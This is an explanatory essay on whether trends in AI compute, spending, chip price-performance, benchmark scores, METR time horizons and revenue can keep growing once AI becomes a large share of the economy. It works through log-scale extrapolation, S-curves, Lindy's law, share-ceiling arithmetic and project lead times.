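# Why AI forecasting trends may break once AI becomes a large economic actor

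## The trends used to forecast AI, and how they assume AI is small

Much forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI) relies on trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. Forecasters take the past growth rate of computing power, prices, test scores, users or revenue and project it to 2028 or 2030. Those rates mostly come from years when AI companies were modest buyers of chips, electricity and capital, and when AI had little effect on the wider economy. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI's inputs and abilities, put AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply) at close to $1 trillion a year. At that size, the earlier growth rates may turn out to be too high or too low.

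### Five families of trend

Forecasters track compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running AI, both for single models and for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated 5 November 2026, reports that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For the industry, the usual measure is the total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led to a surge in demand for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

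How fast AI computing capacity appears to grow depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI counts capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million. But a chip's usefulness depends on more than its peak speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) had grown 4.6-fold.

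Spending is a related trend, because it pays for compute. The cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5-fold a year, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI finds that it rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. To calculate it, Epoch divides the combined performance of each quarter's chips by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance rose even though individual chips became more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016, but has roughly 200 times the performance.

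Usage prices, what customers pay to run a model, depend on hardware and on algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same ability out of less compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year for that progress. If gains of that size applied to running models as well as training them, and sellers passed on all the savings, a fixed level of ability would become three to nine times cheaper each year, but both conditions are large assumptions.

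Benchmark scores, the third family, measure what models can do. A single test stops being informative once models answer nearly all of it correctly, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Scores for models without such reasoning rose by 6 points a year. The best score went from about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

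The other common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. In the original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026).

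METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports its result as a horizon of about one human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis, including the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

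Adoption is harder to measure with one number because people count different things. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, with over half the population using them in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A narrower measure better shows how fast adoption is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* tracks the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge using AI, which rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. It also reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month as of October. That growth reflects heavier use by existing users rather than an increase in their number.

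The last family of trends tracks revenue. The figures come from company disclosures, and analysts usually quote a run rate, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. According to Epoch AI, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew more than ninefold in 2023–2024, but this was early growth from a small base.

### From a straight line to a forecast

Most of these series are roughly exponential: they multiply by the same factor each year instead of adding the same amount. If a quantity starts at y₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it is

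y = y₀ × gᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log y₀ + t × log g.

That is the equation of a straight line in t, with slope log g. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100, so growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line. The forecaster fits a line to the logarithms and extends it. With base-10 logarithms, the slope is the growth in powers of ten per year, which makes it easier to compare quite different trends.

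| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months | 0.60 |
| Chip performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.3× | 7 months | 0.52 |
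| Time horizon, November 2026 update | 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index is missing from the table because it already rises in a straight line on an ordinary axis. To compare the two measures of ability, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which also rises in a roughly straight line. But equal distances on that axis may not be equally hard to cover. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

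Bengio and colleagues extend the fivefold yearly growth in training compute to 2030. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of 5⁵ = 3,125, which they round to 3,000 times the compute of today's models. Epoch AI gives the yearly rate a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Compounded over five years, that interval runs from about 1,000 times (4⁵) to about 7,800 times (6⁵). This range covers only the error in measuring the growth rate and assumes that the rate stays constant.

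Extrapolating a recent trend does not always give an accurate forecast. Chip capacity sold per quarter grew sixfold in 2023, and extending that rate from the end of the year would have predicted an 88-fold increase by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that sales actually grew 2.5-fold a year over the period, which made them about ten times larger. Extrapolation can also predict too little growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 in case the trend had sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours (with a very wide interval, 5.3 to 66), and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.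 The work-week horizon in METR's November update is about twice what the plain extrapolation gave.

The growth rates also depend on the period chosen. The 49% yearly gain in price-performance is an average over two periods. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth in capacity looks faster if the record starts earlier. An older Epoch AI estimate, for the total stock of AI computing capacity since 2022, was 3.3-fold a year.

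There is a deeper difficulty. The early part of an S-curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, also looks straight on a logarithmic axis. In its standard form, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − y/K)

where r is the initial rate and K the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 99% of its initial rate. At half the ceiling, it grows at half of it. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to time horizons for this reason: with no slowdown in the data, tiny differences between points would produce wildly different ceilings. That is a reasonable statistical choice, but it means that a beautifully straight line contains almost no information about how far away the ceiling is.

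### Three ways a trend can depend on smallness

A trend stays straight on a log scale only if whatever drives it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. AI's small size has helped sustain that growth in three ways.

One assumption is that AI developers can buy more inputs without driving up the price. This holds for a small buyer, which can get twice the chips for twice the money. But a buyer large enough to strain supply pushes up the prices it pays, and supply takes time to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Some strain is already visible. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand for chips continues to outstrip supply, and Epoch AI's work on AI's share of US output notes inflation in data centre construction costs.

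If a training budget grows 3.5-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the budget buys about 5.2 times as much compute each year. This is close to the recorded fivefold growth, though the match is rough because the two series cover different purchases. If performance per dollar stopped improving, the same budget growth would yield 3.5-fold annual growth in compute. The published price series might be slow to show such a change, because Epoch AI assigns most chips one price for their whole time on sale and does not capture spot prices.

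A trend can also depend on share headroom, which is how much a quantity can outgrow the total it belongs to before its share reaches a ceiling. Suppose a group of AI companies uses 25% of the world's AI compute, and its compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share then grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, reaching 40% after one year, 64% after two and an impossible 102% after three. At some point in the third year, the group's growth has to slow to the pace of the total, or the total has to grow faster. These numbers are illustrative, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's list.

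Capital and customers run out in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to fund further growth in capex from savings or outside money unless their cash flow grows just as fast. As for customers, the share of mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose about sixfold between April and August 2026, but it can't do so again because that would take it to roughly 150%.

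AI's smallness has mattered in a third way, by limiting AI's effect on its own development. While AI contributed little to research, progress depended on human researchers and chips, and AI's abilities hardly affected how fast those grew. Once AI does a real share of the research, its level of ability starts to affect its rate of improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces more capable models. If each turn of the loop comes faster than the one before, the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards.

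Davidson was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. A similar loop could run through the economy at large. If AI raises output, incomes rise, and spending on chips and AI services rises with them even if its share of income stays the same.

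If any of these conditions permanently stopped holding, the result would be a regime change, meaning a lasting change in a trend's growth rate or form because its causes have changed. Growth tends to slow when AI begins to move the prices of its inputs or runs short of chips, capital or customers to take over, but it can speed up when AI begins to affect research or the economy. If both happen to the same trend in the same year, they may offset each other, and the trend line may stay straight for a while even though its causes are quite different.

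## The view that the trends will hold

People who expect AI's trends to hold agree that growth must eventually stop. They doubt that anyone can predict when, and they point out that most people who have tried predicted a slowdown too early.

### A trend's age as a guide to its future

Scott Alexander made this case in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was answering a common reply to AI forecasts, that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, or sigmoid. Alexander accepts this, but the reply is no use without a date for the slowdown, and estimating that date normally requires knowledge of the process. Epidemiologists can forecast an outbreak because they know how fast the infection spreads and how many people are left to catch it. AI forecasters know what data centres cost and how long they take to build, but they don't know why adding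 compute keeps producing better models, or whether it might stop.

For a process that nobody understands, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The rule follows from supposing that the observer has come upon the trend at a random point in its life. That point is as likely to fall in the first half as in the second, so the median guess for the time left is the trend's present age. More generally, a trend that is a years old will end within the next s years if more than a/(a + s) of its life is already over. The chance of that is

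s / (a + s).

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The median estimate is that it will last another seven years, with a 22% (2/9) chance that it will end within two.

The 22% depends heavily on the starting date. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, and a trend of that age has only an 11% chance of ending within two years. The faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index began in September 2024, which gives 47%. Alexander's own wording favours the youngest trend, because he counts from the last change of shape, and time horizons now double about twice as fast as they did between 2019 and 2025. (The next change of shape could be another speed-up, so 47% is not the chance of a slowdown.)

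In the formula, "about as long again" is the median remaining life of a trend. The mean is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. The formula is one of a family called Pareto distributions, and using the one with a mean remaining life of seven years raises the chance of the trend ending within two years to 40%.

The formula's weakest assumption is that we ask how long a trend will last at a random moment in its life. People tend to ask once the trend has become conspicuous, and AI's trends became conspicuous to economists when the spending grew large. If size is one of the things that end trends, people tend to ask late in a trend's life, and the formula overestimates how long it has left.

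### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Instead of guessing from age, a forecaster could fit an S-curve and read the ceiling off it. A small example shows why METR declines to do this. Take two logistic curves that both start at 1 and at first double every period, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 100,000. After t periods each has reached

y = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ)

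where K is the ceiling.

| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 970 | 24,700 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 99,700 |

The two curves are 3% apart after five periods, when both quantities have grown about thirtyfold, and about 12% apart after seven. By the end they differ by a factor of 100. With measurements as rough as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, nobody could tell the curves apart until the lower one had nearly stopped growing.

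In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve, a type of S-curve, to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The best-fitting curve had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so the fit implied that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that were in line with exponential growth on the day the preprint appeared. By November METR's time horizon estimate had reached a work week.

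Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that data alone could not rule out either shape. Their fit minimised errors in the horizons rather than in their logarithms, so the early models, which had very short horizons, had little effect on the result.

Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats ability as the product of two components, a base model and the reasoning added to it, each following its own S-curve. While every component is in its early phase, the product grows exponentially. Each time one levels off, the growth rate falls, and after the last one the product levels off too. In this model, the exponential trend holds only while researchers keep finding new components. The model put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, but METR's November figures show no slowdown since. Either the date was wrong or a new component has been added.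 The model is compatible with both explanations, which makes it difficult to test.

### Checking the inputs one by one

Examining the inputs that drive a trend gives a firmer basis for extending it. Epoch AI did this in a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It assumed that recent growth would continue unless there was an obvious reason it couldn't, then looked for such reasons. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 would be trained with about 1,000 times the compute used for those of 2025.

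Capital was the main uncertainty. A cluster to train such a model would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP in 2025. Epoch AI thought investors would pay, because AI developers' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year and at that pace would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Companies' existing plans covered continued growth to 2028.

Supplying enough power looked difficult but possible. The largest training runs used over 100 megawatts, and if demand doubled every year, they would come to need about 10 gigawatts, more than almost any single power plant produces. Developers can spread a run over several sites, and they can add gas turbines or solar panels with batteries, which don't need a grid connection.

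A shortage of data looked easier to overcome. Developers could run out of public human-written text before 2027, but images, video and audio might expand the stock of training data tenfold, and models can generate more.

The check on chips is less reassuring than Epoch AI made it sound. Installed capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, well short of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI thought there was room for this difference because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. But if those rates continue for five years, until about the end of the forecast, the largest run would use 40% of the world's AI chips at fourfold growth in training compute, and an impossible 120% at fivefold.

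In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow in 2030. To stay on trend, a run that year would need 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used.

| Constraint | Largest training run possible in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
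| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (the minimum time for steps that must run in sequence) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The high end of every estimate is above the trend, but the low ends for power, chips and data are below it. Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint.

The 2025 report concluded that all the main inputs would probably keep growing to 2030. It also listed what could prove this wrong: a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, or the automation of AI research, which would push growth above the trend.

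This is much better evidence than a trend's age because it deals with causes. Its weakness is its treatment of capital. The 2024 study left investment decisions out of its scope, and the 2025 case for investment is circular: more compute makes models more capable, capable models earn revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. This feedback loop may well be real, and it has held so far. But Epoch AI checked each input while assuming that the others stayed on trend, so its analysis doesn't show what happens to the others if one falls behind.

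### The record of slowdown predictions

Forecasters have called the end of many trends too early. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten recalls that United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and that the yearly *World Energy Outlook* kept predicting that solar installations were about to level off too. Both trends continued. He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases can't show how often trends continue. He also discusses the airspeed record, which stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. Each generation of engine had replaced the last until nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

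The best-known failed forecast of a break in an AI trend concerns spending. In September 2025, George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank wrote that the technology boom would keep adding to economic growth only if investment stayed "parabolic", which he called "highly unlikely" (Edwards, 2025, *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes 'parabolic'*). A year later, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in one quarter, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They had spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, and their plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October.

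The remark therefore failed as a forecast of spending. But Saravelos was talking about the contribution to GDP growth, and part of his argument stands. Growth depends on how much investment rises, so capex that stayed at $730 billion a year would add nothing to it directly. Spending doesn't strictly need to be parabolic, though, because equal yearly increases would keep the contribution roughly level. The October plans also show a small sign of strain, since Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

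Edwards reported another warning that week from the consultancy Bain, which estimated that the world would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for AI's computing power and would fall $800 billion short. It is too early to check that estimate.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the broadest comparison of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. It covers the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

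| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

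The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

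This is strong evidence against the prediction that progress would have slowed by now, but weaker evidence that trends hold, because many of the forecasts failed when progress sped up. Todd attributes his own errors largely to hedging. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extending the new trend would have worked better, but he couldn't determine from the chart which trend to extend.

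Not everything exceeded forecasts. Todd thinks his estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Forecasters have also done reasonably well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median forecast was clearly wrong only on Cybench, a hacking test, where it was 20 points too low.

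### A curve without a cause

Critics of extrapolation object that extending a curve is unjustified unless someone can explain what drives it. Revenue at Jersey Mike's Subs, an American sandwich chain, rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, about 16% a year. After another 68 years at that rate, the chain would take in more than current world output, $111 trillion. Nobody forecasts this, because people roughly understand what limits sandwich sales. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. Six more years of growth at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, 24 times current world output.

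Lindy's law gives a plausible answer in the sandwich example, where a three-year-old trend has only a 4% chance of lasting another 68 years. It does worse with Anthropic's revenue growth. It gives that trend a one-in-three chance of lasting six more years, which can't happen unless the world economy grows enormously in the meantime. The rule fails because it ignores a known limit on revenue, the size of the economy.

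Alexander allows for arguments that AI's trends will end, but he asks anyone who makes one either to model what will end them or to explain why a trend's age is not the best guide to how long it will last. Saying that "all exponentials become sigmoids" does neither. People who argue that AI has become too large for its old growth rates at least give a cause, which they can then quantify.

The record from AI's smaller years is still some evidence against that claim. Forecasters' habit of predicting a levelling-off too soon has little to do with AI's size, and there is no reason to think they have lost it. The spending record is also relevant, because technology investment kept growing quickly after it was already large. In September 2025 Saravelos judged that without it the United States would be in recession or close to it, and it grew quickly for another year. The four companies' yearly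 capex nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026. But tripling again would take it to about $2.2 trillion, and their success in raising the first $500 billion does little to show where the next $1.5 trillion would come from.

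## The view that growth must slow as AI's share rises

Spending on AI has grown far faster than the economy as a whole. This can continue only while AI's share of the economy rises, and that share can't rise forever, so spending growth must eventually slow. The argument requires only a few growth rates and a guess at AI's maximum share, not an explanation of why compute makes models better or a prediction of when investors will pull back.

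### The arithmetic of a rising share

The amount of compute the world buys in a year depends on the size of the economy, the share of it spent on AI, and how much compute a dollar buys. Call world output Y, AI capex as a share of output s, and price-performance p. Then the compute bought is

C = Y × s × p

and its yearly growth is

growth in C = growth in Y × growth in s × growth in p

where each growth rate is a multiple, so that 5% is 1.05. Output and price-performance can keep growing for a long time. The share can't pass 100% and will presumably stop well short of it. Once it stops rising, its term is 1, and compute grows only as fast as the other two terms allow.

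The time this takes depends on how far the share is below its ceiling and how much faster capex grows than output:

years to ceiling = ln(ceiling / current share) / (ln capex growth − ln output growth).

Josh You supplied most of the numbers needed in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). AI capex was approaching 1% of world output. Capex at the largest cloud companies was growing about 70% a year, and chips had historically delivered about 30% more compute per dollar each year. Suppose that output grows 5% a year, including inflation, and that AI capex can reach 10% of it. The time to the ceiling is then

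ln 10 / (ln 1.7 − ln 1.05) = 2.30 / 0.48 = 4.8 years.

Until then, compute purchases grow 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). Afterwards, capex can grow only as fast as output, so compute purchases grow about 1.4-fold a year (1.05 × 1.3). A tenfold increase takes 2.9 years at the first rate and 7.4 years at the second.

The 10% is only an assumption, but the date is not very sensitive to it.

| Ceiling on AI capex, as a share of world output | Years to reach it from 1% |
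|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 9.6 |

Each doubling of the ceiling adds only 1.4 years, so raising it from 2% to 20% of the economy delays the point at which AI's share must stop rising by less than five years. The formula assumes that capex grows at full speed until it hits the ceiling. If growth fades as the share gets close, the slowdown starts sooner and is more gradual.

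Price-performance doesn't affect when the ceiling is reached, but it strongly affects how fast compute purchases grow afterward. Epoch AI's newer estimate, for chips sold since 2023, is that price-performance improves 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the amount of compute bought grows 2.5-fold a year before the ceiling and 1.5-fold a year after it. The 2.5-fold figure matches the growth in chip sales since 2024.

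All of this concerns the compute bought in a year. The installed stock slows down later, because a year's purchases are still large compared with everything bought before. In the worked example, with no chips retired, the stock grows as follows once the share stops rising:

| Years after the ceiling | Growth in compute bought | Growth in installed stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37× | 1.75× |
| 2 | 1.37× | 1.58× |
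| 3 | 1.37× | 1.50× |
| 5 | 1.37× | 1.43× |

Anyone who tracked only the installed stock would see a gradual slowdown where purchases had slowed all at once.

### The same argument about research

The economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to economic growth long before anyone applied it to AI. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, set out to explain why US income per person had grown at a steady 1.8% a year for 125 years, as if the economy had settled into a permanent state. Growth should have risen, because Americans were spending more years in school and a growing share of workers did research. Across the five largest advanced economies, the research share rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 1993, or 3.6% a year.

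Jones answered that they had, and that growth would have been much lower without them. He distinguished a balanced growth path, which can continue forever because all the shares are constant, from a constant growth path, where growth is just as steady but relies on shares that are still rising.

He then split up the growth in US output per hour between 1950 and 1993, which was 2.0% a year. Schooling accounted for about 32% of it and the rising research share for 49%. Only 16% came from growth in the total workforce, which supplies more researchers even at a constant share, and this was the only part that could last. If we split up the growth in compute bought in the worked example for AI the same way, using logarithms of the growth rates, 61% comes from AI's rising share of output, 33% from cheaper compute and 6% from world economic growth.

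Jones's case also shows that the argument is little help in predicting when growth will slow if the share is small and rises slowly. An early version of his paper was titled "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth", but research employed less than 1% of workers, and growing at 3.6% a year, that share would take over 60 years to reach 10%. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, still expected a slowdown eventually, but thought that new researchers in China, India and other emerging economies might delay it for a few decades. In the worked example, AI's share of output rises about 62% a year, which leaves far less time before growth must slow.

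### How much of the world's compute the leading labs use

An AI developer can grow faster than the world's supply of compute by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
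|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, the share was about half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, other companies running freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

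OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's installed compute tripled in 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that two labs will soon control most of the world's compute. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter, he measures compute in gigawatts and estimates that the world's total doubles each year while the combined total of the two leading labs triples. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic held 15–20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. At Patel's growth rates, they would hold 51–68% by the end of 2028.

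Labs can increase their share of AI compute even if no one makes more chips. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as part of a deal costing up to $15 billion a year. But other customers hold much of the remaining compute on long contracts, so it may be expensive to get.

After that, the leading labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. If chip performance per dollar improves 45% a year, capex would have to grow almost 2.8-fold a year for that supply to keep growing fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach $21 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of current world output. Josh You concludes that labs' compute growth will slow unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, though he expects no sudden "wall" in progress. He also warns that the record is too short to establish stable trends for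 either the labs or the world. The arithmetic is sound, but the projected dates depend heavily on two years of growth at one company.

### Training runs cannot keep getting longer

The compute used to train frontier models has grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because developers have made training runs longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models released since 2020.

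This has a limit, because long runs go out of date. Suppose a developer wants a model finished by a certain day. A longer run gives the chips more time to work but has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress is threefold a year and that hardware improves 1.35-fold. So r is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress makes it shorter. At sixfold a year for algorithms, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit would be under six months.

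On the current trend, frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the lost growth, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4) a year instead of fivefold. Developers can make up the difference by using more chips at once, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites, but this uses up their share of the world's chips sooner.

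### Larger projects take longer to build

Growth could also slow well before any share reaches its ceiling, because large projects take longer. Epoch AI argued this in 2025, assuming that investors would not commit trillions of dollars at once while returns were so uncertain. They would pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earned, and then decide on the next. Each round therefore lasts at least as long as the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. Lead times grow with the size of the investment because larger projects run into slower parts of the supply chain.

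| One lab's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

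Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year, which pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times moved that date to about 2035. The date moved by about five years, for less than two tenfold increases, because the delays accumulate.

Epoch AI had doubts about its own projection. Better tests might let investors judge an AI model's value before it goes on sale. Data centres can also be built faster than usual. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. A government might pay for a crash programme, and robots might one day speed up construction. Epoch AI was also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its projection assumed that a tenfold increase would add a year, but in discussing its doubts it wrote that the increase might add four months instead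 of eight.

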